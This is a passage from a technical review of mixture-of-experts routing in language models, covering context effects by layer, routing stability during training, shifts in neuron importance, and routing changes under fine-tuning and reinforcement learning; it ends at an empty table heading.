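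Real sentences vary more than the two in the example, so the router's choices of experts would be less regular. The table shows invented counts for 200 occurrences of "bank", with the router selecting two experts each time.

| Expert | Selected in 100 sentences about money | Selected in 100 sentences about rivers | Share of all 200 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 95% |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 45% |
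| 3 | 10 | 80 | 45% |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 15% |

A pooled count would show only the last column. By that count, "bank" has a vocabulary specialisation of 95% for expert 1, which looks like routing by token identity. But the last column would be the same if experts 2 and 3 had each been chosen 45 times in both kinds of sentence, and then context would have no effect.

When the token appears in two random sentences about money, an average of 0.95² + 0.80² + 0.10² + 0.15² ≈ 1.58 of its two experts are the same. For a sentence about money and one about a river, the average is only 1.09. So the token is routed to some experts much more often than others, but its routing also depends on context.

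An auditor can infer how the model has interpreted the word from experts 2 and 3. An auditor who logs only the highest-scoring expert for each token would record expert 1 almost every time and miss the difference in interpretation.

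## How does the influence of context on routing change with layer depth?

In the first layers, the router chooses experts mostly based on the token itself. Context has more influence in the middle layers, where the same token is sent to fewer of the same experts across different texts, and different tokens in similar contexts share more experts. Routing in the last layers varies more between models and can depend on the language of the text or the word the model is about to output.

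### 851 programs from one prompt

Hayashi and colleagues made the most detailed layer-by-layer comparison. They gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B a single task, writing a C function that sorts a million integers, most of them already in order. At points where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain, they continued the text with several alternative tokens, producing 851 complete programs that began identically and then diverged.

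They grouped programs that compiled to the same machine instructions, lined up the token sequences, and compared expert sets at matching positions. The two programs had the same token at some of these positions and different tokens at others. The table covers pairs of programs from different groups. The numbers of shared experts are upper limits because they were converted from average similarities.

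| Layer (0–39) | Same token: Jaccard similarity | Experts shared, of 8 | Different tokens: Jaccard similarity | Experts shared, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.709 | 6.6 | 0.101 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.513 | 5.4 | 0.103 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.495 | 5.3 | 0.190 | 2.6 |
| 14 | 0.485 | 5.2 | 0.223 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.437 | 4.9 | 0.194 | 2.6 |
| 26 | 0.433 | 4.8 | 0.188 | 2.5 |
| 34 | 0.483 | 5.2 | 0.156 | 2.2 |
| 38 | 0.401 | 4.6 | 0.118 | 1.7 |

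In layer 0, two positions with the same token share about five more experts than two positions with different tokens. The difference falls to a little over two experts in layers 14 to 26 and is about three in layers 34 and 38. Token identity therefore affects routing in every layer, but least in the middle layers. Even in layer 0, the same token is routed to slightly different sets of experts, because attention has already mixed in some context.

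The two trends together are better evidence of context's influence than either alone. Near-ties between experts could explain why the same token shares fewer experts across contexts in the middle layers, since small differences in the hidden state would then change the choice. But near-ties wouldn't make different tokens share more experts, whereas shared context would.

The type of attention a layer uses doesn't seem to affect routing similarity. Thirty of the model's 40 layers use linear attention, which needs less computation than the full attention used in the other ten. Hayashi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups.

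Small changes in context changed the routing. In the largest group of equivalent programs, 99.6% of the differences were comments or blank lines. Yet across pairs of programs from the same group, the same token shared on average at most 7.2 experts in layer 0 and 5.8 of the eight in layer 26. Rounding may account for a little of the change in experts.

Hayashi and colleagues conclude that context dominates routing in the middle layers, but their table can't establish this because all the programs were close variants of one solution. The same token never appeared in an unrelated context, so the comparison probably understates how much context can change.

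A smaller test in the same paper gives a better idea of how much the token and its context each affect routing. Hayashi and colleagues tracked routing similarity in 20 pairs of programs from the point where the two texts split. Averaged over all layers, the same token shared up to 5.9 experts just after the split but only 3.6 after 200 more tokens. Different tokens shared 3.3 just after the split, when their contexts were still almost identical, and 1.3 later. The same token in contexts that had drifted apart shared about as many experts as different tokens in nearly the same context. Few pairs contribute to the later figures, since only 2% of distant positions had the same token in both programs.

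### Neighbouring tokens

Different tokens may also share more experts in the middle layers because the router sends tokens of all kinds to the same few experts. Any two tokens would then share some experts regardless of context. In Qwen3.5, one expert in layer 14 receives a very large share of tokens, and Hayashi and colleagues don't correct for this effect separately in each layer.

Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, did make this correction in two other Qwen models. They were studying a way to speed up text generation in which a large model checks several drafted tokens at once. Checking takes less work when the tokens share experts, so they measured how many experts neighbouring tokens have in common. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words with nearly the same context.

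The table gives the average number of shared experts, out of eight, with the number expected from the experts' popularity in brackets.

| Position in the network | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.8 (0.7) | 0.9 (0.6) |
| A middle layer | 3.5 (0.9) | 4.0 (0.8) |
| Last layer | 1.8 (1.1) | 1.8 (0.8) |

The number expected from popularity stays near one across the layers, so popularity can't explain the peak in the middle layers. The pattern has the same shape in all three models. Popularity could still play a larger part in Hayashi and colleagues' single sorting task, because the texts here were answers to a broad set of chat prompts.

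Some of the overlap is very local. In Qwen3-30B, neighbouring tokens shared 43% of their experts on average across layers, and tokens four places apart shared 31%. The overlap would be 12% if it came only from some experts being used more often than others. Much of the similarity therefore extends beyond the immediate wording.

### The same text in different languages

Translations are another test because they keep a text's meaning but change most of its tokens. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran translated passages through Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's softmax shares over all tokens and measured how far this average differed from the English version's.

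The difference was large in the first and last layers and small in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. It was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, French and Chinese showed the pattern but most other languages didn't. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that OLMoE handles those other languages too poorly to connect them with English.

For this pattern, Hayashi and colleagues cite *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Zheng, Huang and colleagues used expert choices instead of softmax shares, and compared each language's most-used experts with those of English. The table gives the Jaccard similarity between these sets in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

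| Language | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Thai | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Similarity falls sharply from the middle to the late layers for every language. It rises from the early to the middle layers for some languages, but barely for Russian and not at all for Japanese. Zheng and colleagues say their layer results largely confirm the earlier study. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also places language-specific processing in the early and late layers.

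These results fit the Qwen3.5 table, since in both, different tokens with related content share the most experts in the middle layers. They don't show how the experts for a particular token change, because they pool whole passages or collections of text.

Subject matter seems to affect routing most in the middle layers, where language affects it least. Bandarkar and colleagues found this pattern when they compared medical and mathematical English with general English, although it was weaker than the pattern for language.

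An experiment also suggests that the shared experts in the middle layers improve performance. Bandarkar and colleagues raised the routing scores of middle-layer experts that English text on the same kind of task often activated. This improved results in other languages by 1–2% in the three models they tried. Similar changes outside the middle layers only made results worse.

### The last layers and the next word

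Context seems to influence routing more in the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b. Wang and colleagues compared two uses of "apple" and found that they shared fewer experts in later layers than in the first. The comparison covers only this word, with a short sentence as a second case, so it illustrates the trend but doesn't measure its size.

OLMoE seems to show the reverse. Muennighoff and colleagues found that vocabulary specialisation, the share of a vocabulary item's occurrences that go to one expert, is higher in later layers. If a high score meant that the token alone decides the routing, context would matter less with depth.

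But they also found that later layers specialise more in the token the model is about to predict than in the one it has just read. Suppose the word "New" occurs 100 times, and the model predicts "York" after 50 of them, "Zealand" after 30 and "Year" after 20. If a late layer chooses its top expert by the predicted word, with a different expert for each, the vocabulary specialisation of "New" as the token just read is only 50%, while all three predicted words score 100%. The high scores in this example reflect context dependence, because the earlier text determines what the model predicts after "New".

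High scores for expected words don't prove this by themselves. If "York" nearly always follows "New", an expert that receives every "New" will also have a high score for "York". Words such as "of", which follow many different words, would be a better test.

The results therefore depend on which token a study assigns to each routing choice, especially in late layers. When the router processes "New" and the model then writes "York", Chen and colleagues record the choice under "York", while Muennighoff and colleagues calculate scores both ways. A study that uses only one label could find strong or weak dependence on the token in the same layer, depending on which label it uses.

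The measures also differ in that Muennighoff and colleagues' layer comparison uses only the top expert, while the Qwen3.5 figures use all eight. If a token keeps its top expert from one occurrence to the next but the other seven change, its specialisation is 100% and its Jaccard similarity is 0.07. OLMoE's specialisation score could therefore rise with depth even if the full expert sets became more dependent on context.

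These differences in measurement remove the direct contradiction, but they don't show that OLMoE follows the Qwen pattern. OLMoE is a smaller model with fewer experts, and it was tested on ordinary web pages instead of programs for one task. Comparing how OLMoE routes the same words in different sentences, layer by layer, would separate the effect of the measure from the effects of the model and the text.

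Routing in the last layers can also depend on whether the model is reading a prompt or writing an answer. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. In the deeper layers, the model used almost the same experts for both prompts. As it wrote its answer to the exam question, the experts it used became less similar to those used for the Wimbledon passage.

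They then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those used most on a single unrelated paragraph. Removing the other 20 from each layer raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10%, but raised it substantially on text that included answers.

Wang and colleagues suspect that these layers route the prompts similarly because gpt-oss starts its responses with nearly the same tokens. The similarity weakened when they removed the standard chat formatting, and they didn't see a comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5-21B, a model without a reasoning stage. An auditor who tested gpt-oss-20b only on prompts would greatly underestimate how much the routers in its last layers respond to context.

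### A fixed rule and a fixed assignment

In OLMoE and FLAME-MoE, routing generally settles sooner during training in later layers. Routing that settles early in a layer could still depend strongly on context.

Routing can settle during training and still depend on context, because the router can settle on a fixed rule that selects experts from a token's hidden state, which already contains context. Under a fixed assignment, by contrast, each vocabulary item would get the same experts every time. Router saturation tests whether the rule has settled by comparing two checkpoints on the same text, so each token has the same context both times. Even a saturation of 100% therefore does not show whether "bank" gets the same experts in another sentence.

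According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the first three layers of the DeepSeek-V4 models choose experts with a hash function, a preset formula that turns a token's vocabulary number into a list of experts. Routing in these layers is therefore settled before training starts and can't respond to context. This probably does little harm so early in the network, where learned routers also rely mostly on the token.

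A toy example shows how a fixed rule can respond to context in one layer but not in another. A router chooses two of three experts, with the rows r₁ = (1, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.3) and r₃ = (0.5, −0.3). The first number in the hidden state represents the token "bank" and the second represents context. Both layers use the same rows, so only the amount of context differs.

| Layer and sentence | Hidden state | Scores of experts 1, 2, 3 | Expert set |
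|---|---|---|---|
| Early, about money | (1, 0.1) | 1.00, 0.63, 0.47 | {1, 2} |
| Early, about a river | (1, −0.1) | 1.00, 0.57, 0.53 | {1, 2} |
| Late, about money | (1, 1) | 1.00, 0.90, 0.20 | {1, 2} |
| Late, about a river | (1, −1) | 1.00, 0.30, 0.80 | {1, 3} |

The example also suggests why later layers might settle sooner. Suppose further training changes r₂ slightly in both layers, to (0.55, 0.3). In the early layer, expert 2's score for the river sentence falls to 0.52, just below expert 3's 0.53, so the expert set changes to {1, 3}. Saturation at the earlier checkpoint is 75% in that layer. The late layer depends more on context, but its expert sets stay the same because the gaps between experts 2 and 3 are at least 0.5, so its saturation is 100%.

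This is untested in real models, but one result points in this direction. Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing entropy, a measure of how evenly the router spreads its softmax shares over the experts, falls with depth. Later routers concentrate their shares more, so small changes in weights may reverse fewer of their choices. However, entropy summarizes the shares of all the experts, so it doesn't directly measure the gap between the last selected expert and the next one, which determines how easily a choice reverses. Researchers could measure that gap in each layer at OLMoE's public checkpoints.

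A fixed routing rule can use only the context that reaches the router. To test whether more context would help, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also gave the router hidden states from earlier layers and from similar nearby tokens in *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts*. In small models trained for 20,000 steps, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 27.8 with this addition and 29.1 with an ordinary router. The ordinary hidden state may therefore lack some context useful for routing, but the modified router also has extra weights, which could explain part of the gain.

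The evidence on which layers settle first comes mostly from OLMoE and FLAME-MoE, while the clearest results on how context affects routing at different depths come from Qwen models and gpt-oss-20b. Researchers could measure both in one model by tracking the same words, in the same set of contrasting sentences, across OLMoE's training checkpoints. If the explanation above is right, the later layers should start routing the contrasting uses differently early in training and continue to do so.

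## When routing stops changing, do the experts stop changing too?

No, the experts can keep changing. In OLMoE and OpenMoE, the importance of the parts inside each expert kept shifting long after much of the routing had settled. A description of what an expert does can therefore go out of date even if the expert still receives the same tokens.

### Scoring the neurons inside an expert

An expert consists of many small units called neurons. Each OLMoE expert has 1,024 of them. For every token, a neuron produces one number, its activation a, and multiplies its list of output weights w by that number. The expert's output is the sum of these products, which the gate weight g then scales. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* scores a neuron's importance for a collection of texts as

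I = √(Σ (g a)²) × ‖w‖, summed over all tokens

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and g is zero for tokens that go to other experts. Suppose an expert receives two tokens with gate weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and one of its neurons has activations of 6 and 20. The products are 3 and 4, and the root of 9 + 16 is 5. If w has a length of 2, the neuron's score is 10.

The score picks out neurons that a model depends on. In six finished models, removing the 10% of neurons with the highest scores for code cut the results on two programming tests to 0.4% or less. Removing a random 10% lowered results by at most 16 points on any of nine tests.

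### Small steps that add up

The paper ranks all the neurons in a layer by this score, and ranks the experts by the sum of their neurons' scores. It then compares the rankings at different checkpoints on the same texts, which cover eleven groups such as mathematics, medicine and law. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Ranking compared | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
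|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring checkpoints: experts, by score | 0.990 | 0.916 |
| Neighbouring checkpoints: neurons, by score | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| First and last checkpoint: experts, by score | 0.433 | 0.526 |
| First and last checkpoint: experts, by tokens received | 0.543 | 0.190 |
| First and last checkpoint: neurons, by score | 0.337 | 0.450 |

The values for neighbouring checkpoints are medians and the others are means. OLMoE's first checkpoint here comes after 20 billion tokens and OpenMoE's after 200 billion, so the table leaves out the earliest and fastest changes.

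The difference between 0.990 and 0.939 is weak evidence by itself. An expert's score is the sum of 1,024 neuron scores, and if each of those moved up or down at random, the changes would mostly cancel. Experts would then look more stable than neurons even without any systematic change inside them. The drop to 0.337 over the whole run is more informative because it shows that the small steps accumulate instead of reversing.

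The contrast between stable experts and changing neurons is also weaker over the whole run, because the ranking of the experts changed a great deal too. In OpenMoE, the order of experts by number of tokens received changed even more than the order of neurons. Experts with nearly equal loads can trade places after a small shift, which may explain part of this. Still, the reordering fits poorly with Xue and colleagues' claim that OpenMoE's routing hardly changed, which they based mainly on plots of two vocabulary items.

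### Can routing explain the changes inside experts?

A neuron's score depends on which tokens its expert receives, so changes in routing alone could reorder the neurons. The paper checks this by counting cases in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. Each case is one layer, one group of texts and one pair of neighbouring checkpoints. OLMoE had 240 such cases and OpenMoE had 27. On separate texts, 209 of the OLMoE cases and 22 of the OpenMoE cases met both conditions again.

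These cases show that neurons can reorganise while the load stays almost constant, but they don't show that this is typical. The paper chose them because their neurons had changed a lot, and they make up 4% of OLMoE cases and 10% of OpenMoE cases.

The 5% limit is also looser than it sounds, because it applies to each expert's total load. If two experts each receive a quarter of the tokens and then swap all of them, the load shift is zero, even though half of all tokens now go to a different expert. Router saturation would detect the swap. A stricter control would score neurons only on tokens whose expert set was the same at both checkpoints.

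For the same cases, the paper separates changes in an expert's total importance from changes in how that importance is spread over its neurons. If m is an expert's share of the layer's importance and q is a neuron's share of its expert's importance, the neuron's share of the layer is mq. The change in that share splits exactly into two parts:

Δ(mq) = q̄ Δm + m̄ Δq

where the bars mark averages of the two checkpoints. Suppose m rises from 10% to 12% and q from 2% to 4%. The first part is 3% × 2% = 0.06%, and the second is 11% × 2% = 0.22%. In this example, 79% of the change comes from within the expert.

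The median figure was 78% in OLMoE and 65% in OpenMoE, and the part within experts was larger in all 267 cases. Selecting experts with stable loads favours this result, since they are less likely to gain or lose much total importance. But the changes aren't just noise from a particular set of texts, because 89% of the largest 1% of changes in OLMoE went in the same direction on separate texts.

The important neurons changed, but the degree of specialisation hardly did. At each OLMoE checkpoint, the paper took the top 6.25% of neurons for each group of texts. After 20 billion tokens, two samples from the same group already shared 71% of these neurons, while samples from different groups shared 21%. This gap stayed between 48 and 50 points throughout pretraining. Measuring only the degree of specialisation would therefore miss that many of the important neurons had been replaced.

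### What happens when an expert is removed

Removing an expert tests its contribution more directly. Jha and colleagues set all the weights of one expert to zero in a finished model, left the router alone, and measured how much the prediction error rose on web text. They repeated this for every expert and took the median.

They used the test to study repeated training data. Each model trained on a fixed number of tokens, either all new text or a smaller collection repeated many times. For example, 1.6 billion training tokens with 32 repetitions contain only 50 million tokens of distinct text.

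Repeating training text harmed mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. With all-new text, a small model with 64 experts had a loss of 4.53 on C4, compared with 4.86 for a dense model with the same number of active parameters. After 32 repetitions, the mixture-of-experts model did worse than the dense model, with a loss of 6.04 compared with 5.27.

The harm from removing an expert also grew between one and 32 repetitions, by a factor of 1.1 in models with 16 experts and 2.3 in models with 128. Routing became slightly more stable over most of this range, so unstable routing can't explain the increase.

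Jha and colleagues suggest that settled routing makes the problem worse, because each expert trains on the same small portion of the text at every repetition. In a model that uses 4 of 64 experts per token, an expert with an average load processes a sixteenth of the text. With 50 million different tokens, that expert trains on about 3 million of them 32 times each, while a dense network trains on all 50 million.

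If removing an expert hurts the model more, though, that doesn't prove the expert has a more distinct specialty. The expert may produce larger outputs, so that removing it disturbs the later layers more. The test also used only finished models, so it compares training runs and doesn't follow one expert over the course of training.

### Does dropout make routing more or less stable?

Dropout sets a random part of each layer's output to zero during training, so the model can't depend too heavily on any one part. Jha and colleagues found that dropout greatly reduced overfitting to repeated text. It also lowered the removal cost at every repetition rate they tried.

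The paper describes dropout's effect on routing in three incompatible ways. According to the main text, models with dropout have less settled routing after 64 repetitions. In the conclusion, dropout has no effect on how settled the routing is. According to an appendix caption, routing stability rises with more dropout.

The caption is probably right, because the sentence in the main text adds that this happens "even though they overfit far less", which makes sense only if routing with dropout is at least as settled as routing without it. That sentence may be missing a "no" before "less".

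Whether dropout makes routing more or less stable matters for the paper's argument that overfitting comes mainly from what the experts learn and not from the routing. The argument holds if dropout reduces overfitting while routing stays as stable as before or becomes more stable. If routing becomes less stable, part of dropout's benefit could come from sending tokens to more varied experts.

### Routing that keeps reorganising

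Two studies found gradual changes in routing itself after the early phase. In FLAME-MoE, Kang and colleagues traced a rise in experts' preferences for particular tokens. Some experts in the last layer developed clear preferences early, while others did so slowly or with reversals. Part of the rise comes from how the tokens were selected, and the rest is still compatible with early settling.

Suppose an expert receives 60 of a word's 100 occurrences halfway through training, and the same 60 plus 20 more at the end. Its share of the word's occurrences has risen from 60% to 80%, although the routing of only 20 occurrences has changed. Most layers of FLAME-MoE had passed 70% saturation at the midpoint, so changes of this size were still possible.

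Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied OLMoE at ten evenly spaced checkpoints. "Grokking" is when a model gets better at new problems long after its error on the training data has levelled off. The researchers selected training texts whose loss had become low and then stayed near its final value, and examined how their routing changed afterwards. They call these texts memorised, but OLMoE goes through its data only about once, so a text's loss can level off before the model has trained on it.

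For each text and layer, they averaged the gate weights over all tokens and listed the experts from highest to lowest average weight, stopping when the weights added up to 70% of the total. The lists from all 16 layers form the text's path. They compared two texts' paths by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one path into the other.

After the loss levelled off, paths for texts in the same subject area became more similar. The similarity between paths for mathematical texts and code showed no steady trend, so the change wasn't a general drift towards the same experts. Within a subject area, paths converged most in the early layers and less in the deeper ones, and they moved further apart in the final layer.

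This doesn't conflict with early settling, because saturation compares the same token at two checkpoints, while edit distance compares two texts at one checkpoint. Edit distance also depends on gate weights. If two texts have the lists 3, 1, 5 and 3, 5, 1 in some layer, the distance is 2, but a small change in one text's gate weights could reduce it to zero without changing any expert set.

Some of the convergence probably comes from changed expert sets. The evenly spaced checkpoints cover the long, slow phase of OLMoE's training, when even the most settled layers replaced about a fifth of their expert choices after the 40% mark. The layer patterns also partly agree, since early layers settled later in the saturation data and their paths changed most here.

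Li and colleagues propose using the paths to monitor a model's progress, because path distance correlated with test accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98. With at most ten checkpoints, however, almost any quantity that falls steadily during training would correlate strongly with accuracy that rises steadily. Their theory also assumes fixed routing and trains only the experts, so it can't explain why the paths change.

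### When an expert label goes out of date

An expert label can describe the tokens an expert receives or what the expert does with them. Stable routing is evidence only that the first kind of label still holds. Suppose routing is identical at two checkpoints, so router saturation is 100%, and expert 17 receives all digits at both. At the earlier checkpoint, its most important neurons make another digit more likely to come next, while at the later one they favour a unit such as "km". The label "receives digits" is correct at both checkpoints, but "continues a number" is correct only at the earlier one.

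A change in the neuron ranking doesn't prove that a label has failed. If two neurons in an expert exchanged all their weights, their ranks would change but the expert would compute the same thing. The expert's overall role could also stay the same after a less exact exchange, in which some neurons gradually take over the functions of others. Conversely, a label can fail even if the expert's weights stay the same, because later layers may start to use its output differently.

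Some labels don't carry over because they never described a real specialty. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a simple classifier on each OLMoE expert's output to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. Across 11 checkpoints, the five best experts at one checkpoint and the five best at the next had less than one expert in common on average (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.09, compared with about 0.04 for random selection).

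An auditor who labeled the top experts "moral" would have had to replace nearly all of the labels each time. But in the finished model's best layer, all 64 experts allowed at least 84% accuracy. The test set had only 96 sentences, so a difference of one or two sentences could decide which experts ranked highest. Checking the unlabeled experts' accuracy would have revealed the problem at the first checkpoint.

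When a label describes an expert's function, the safest way to check it is to repeat the original test on the checkpoint being audited. If removing expert 17 used to harm arithmetic and little else, the auditor can remove it again and see whether the effect is the same. Running Jha and colleagues' removal test on OLMoE's public checkpoints, with several kinds of text, would show how long such labels usually stay accurate.

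### Do routers settle before the experts are ready?

In *Ban&Pick*, Chen and colleagues argue that how often the router uses each expert becomes fixed early, so it underuses experts that mature later. They argue that the balancing penalty also contributes, because it limits how often the router can use any one expert while routing is still settling.

Some evidence suggests that routers settle before experts. Li and colleagues found that changes in the size of OLMoE's weights died down fastest in the routers and slowest in the experts. Size is a crude measure, since weights can change from (3, 4) to (4, 3) while their overall length stays at 5. The neuron rankings are stronger evidence that experts continue to develop.

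There is less evidence that expert usage freezes. The rankings of experts by tokens received at the first and last checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.543 in OLMoE and 0.190 in OpenMoE. Usage was much more stable over short intervals, but it didn't stay fixed for the rest of training.

Chen and colleagues tested the consequence in finished models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they removed frequently used experts one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions on mathematical problems changed. Most removals made almost no difference, but three had a clearly larger effect. The researchers then promoted these three "key experts" by using them more often. Whenever one ranked between ninth and sixteenth for a token, it took the place of the selected expert that had the lowest gate weight.

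Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 80.7% to 85.3%, or seven more correct answers out of 150 across five runs. The same approach with other experts raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 65.7% to 69.2%. So the router's choices leave some room for improvement on particular tasks.

These gains don't show that early settling is to blame. The balancing penalty could limit the use of helpful experts even if the router kept adapting throughout training. Training on all kinds of text may also leave the router less suited to mathematics, which a change tuned to mathematics can correct. When Chen and colleagues made the key experts replace other selected experts regardless of rank, accuracy fell on two of three mathematics tests. Adding them as extra experts regardless of rank brought only modest gains. So the router's ranking still contained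 useful information about when those experts would help.

Fixing the routing early doesn't have to harm a model's general performance either. StableMoE predicted text slightly better when its routing stayed frozen after the first 10% of training. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) and Mohamud and colleagues both found that models with routers frozen at random weights performed about as well as those with learned routers. Experts that are still learning after the router has settled can adapt to its choices.

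Chen and colleagues acknowledge that separating the causes would require repeating pretraining with different routing or balancing rules, which they couldn't do. OLMoE's checkpoints allow a test that takes less compute. If outdated routing is the problem, promoting key experts should help little at early checkpoints and more at later ones, as the experts change further from their state when the router settled.

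## Do fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and serving software change the routing?

All three can change the routing. Fine-tuning tends to leave overall expert use about the same, but in one model where researchers compared individual tokens, more than half of each token's experts changed. Reinforcement learning can concentrate tokens on a few experts within 20 steps. Even without further training, two programs running the same model choose at least one different expert for nearly every token.

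### Fine-tuning and expert totals

A newly pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They often follow this with reinforcement learning and preference optimisation, which trains the model towards the better of two answers.

The early evidence suggested that fine-tuning hardly affects routing. Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE's load-balancing loss on the fine-tuning data barely moved, from 12.22 to 12.16, and that the experts' shares of the tokens stayed similar. Xue and colleagues also saw little change in OpenMoE. (The OLMoE values look high because perfect balance comes to 1 in the formula given earlier. If the software counted all eight selections of each token, perfect balance would be 8.)

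*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* extends its importance rankings to the later training stages of OLMoE and Instella-MoE. Across post-training, the median correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is above 0.99 for both experts and neurons.

That median covers three post-training steps for each model, and the largest change occurs in the first, from the base model to the fine-tuned model. For this step, the expert rankings correlate at 0.989 in OLMoE and 0.915 in Instella-MoE, and the neuron rankings at 0.972 and 0.853. For the two later steps, all the medians exceed 0.997. In Instella-MoE, fine-tuning reordered the neurons more than either of the two training stages just before it.

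Expert labels written for a base model need checking after fine-tuning, while labels written for the fine-tuned model are more likely to stay accurate after preference optimisation. But importance rankings, like the balancing loss, are aggregated over many tokens, so they don't show whether a particular token still goes to the same experts.

### Fine-tuning token by token

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, measured both total expert use and individual routing choices. They fine-tuned Moonlight-16B-A3B, which selects 6 of 64 experts, for five passes over 20,000 examples of either mathematics or programming. They then ran about 5,000 other tokens from the same source through both the original and fine-tuned models.

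In the table, "load moved" is half the sum of the changes in all experts' shares. "Experts kept" is the average number of a token's six original experts that the fine-tuned model still selects.

| Fine-tuning method | Maths: load moved | Maths: experts kept | Code: load moved | Code: experts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing loss | 32.0% | 2.8 | 31.5% | 2.9 |
| Balancing loss | 30.6% | 2.5 | 31.7% | 2.3 |
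| Penalty for moving the router's weights | 31.2% | 2.9 | 32.1% | 2.9 |
| Bias towards the original routing | 31.0% | 2.9 | 32.7% | 2.9 |

Every method replaced more than half of each token's experts. Two random sets of six would share about 0.6 experts on average, so much of the original routing survived. However, a technique that requires the whole expert set to stay the same would fail for most tokens.

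The totals are also misleading about which method changed the routing most. On mathematics, the balancing loss moved the least load but kept the fewest of each token's original experts. On code, the first two methods moved almost the same load, but one kept half an expert more per layer. Opposite moves cancel out in the totals, so OLMoE's balancing loss could stay nearly constant even if many tokens were rerouted.

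OLMoE's routing may have changed less than Moonlight's. Moonlight's fine-tuning in this experiment was narrow and damaged the model. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 26% to 14% after training on mathematics without a balancing loss. A gentler procedure might preserve more of the routing. OLMoE's checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning are public, so measuring how much its routing changed would take little work.

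In the third row of the table, a penalty discouraged the router's weights from moving, but tokens still kept only 2.9 of their six experts. If the weights did stay close to their original values, most of the rerouting must have come from changed hidden states. Lee and colleagues report that the fine-tuning tool Unsloth switches off router training entirely. Even with the router frozen, an auditor can't assume that a model fine-tuned this way has kept its old routing.

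Keeping the router near its original behaviour can improve performance, though not in every model. After training on mathematics, Moonlight scored 45.8% on mathematics tests with the bias and 29.4% without it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the bias made almost no difference after training on mathematics, and the model scored one point lower with it after training on code. When Lee and colleagues instead forced all tokens in a question or an answer through the experts that the original router had favoured on average for that passage, Moonlight did worse than with the gentler bias.

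### A trillion-parameter model with a drifting router

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses to a problem. A program or another model grades them, and training makes the better responses more likely. Developers rely on this stage to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports a severe case of routing drift during this stage. The larger MiMo-V2.6 model has about a trillion parameters and selects 8 of 384 experts per layer. Xiaomi trained it once with a trainable router and once with a frozen one, and tracked expert load in layer 9.

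| Load in layer 9 | Trainable router, start | Trainable router, after 20 steps | Frozen router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest expert, compared with the mean | 6 times | 16 times | about 5.5 times |
| Experts with less than a tenth of the mean load | 0.5% | 22% | about 1% |

In the 20-step model, the 22% amounts to about 84 experts that hardly took part. At the batch size Xiaomi describes, each step processes at least 2.7 billion tokens, so the 20 steps would use more than twice as many tokens as FLAME-MoE's whole pretraining run.

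To find the cause, Xiaomi restored the router's original weights in the model from step 20 and left everything else as trained. The load returned almost to its initial balance, and the benchmark scores stayed the same. So the drift was in the router's own weights, and the skills the model had gained didn't depend on it. Xiaomi then froze the router for the main training run.

Two versions of a model with equal benchmark scores distributed tokens very differently, so an auditor can't treat unchanged performance as evidence of unchanged routing. The experiment also doesn't show that the restored router made the same choices as before reinforcement learning. The published figures are totals for a single layer, and as in Moonlight, changed hidden states could have sent individual tokens to new experts while the load stayed balanced.

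### Changes from one update to the next

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that after each reinforcement learning update of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, roughly 10% of the experts selected for the same response were different. That is about 38 of the model's 384 expert choices for each token.

If each update permanently changed another 10% of the routing choices, fewer than half of the original choices would remain after seven updates. But many of the changes could be switches between experts with nearly equal scores that reverse at the next update. The 10% figure doesn't distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones, and neither does agreement between neighbouring checkpoints.

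Peng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *PADD*, followed a different quantity, which they call router-shift. It is the distance between the router's softmax shares before and after an update:

Γ = √(Σ (pⱼ − pⱼ′)²), summed over all experts

where pⱼ and pⱼ′ are expert j's old and new shares. Peng and colleagues averaged it over tokens and layers. The table shows the values late in training for three methods. GRPO is a widely used algorithm that compares several responses to the same problem.

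| Method | Step 480 | Step 540 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
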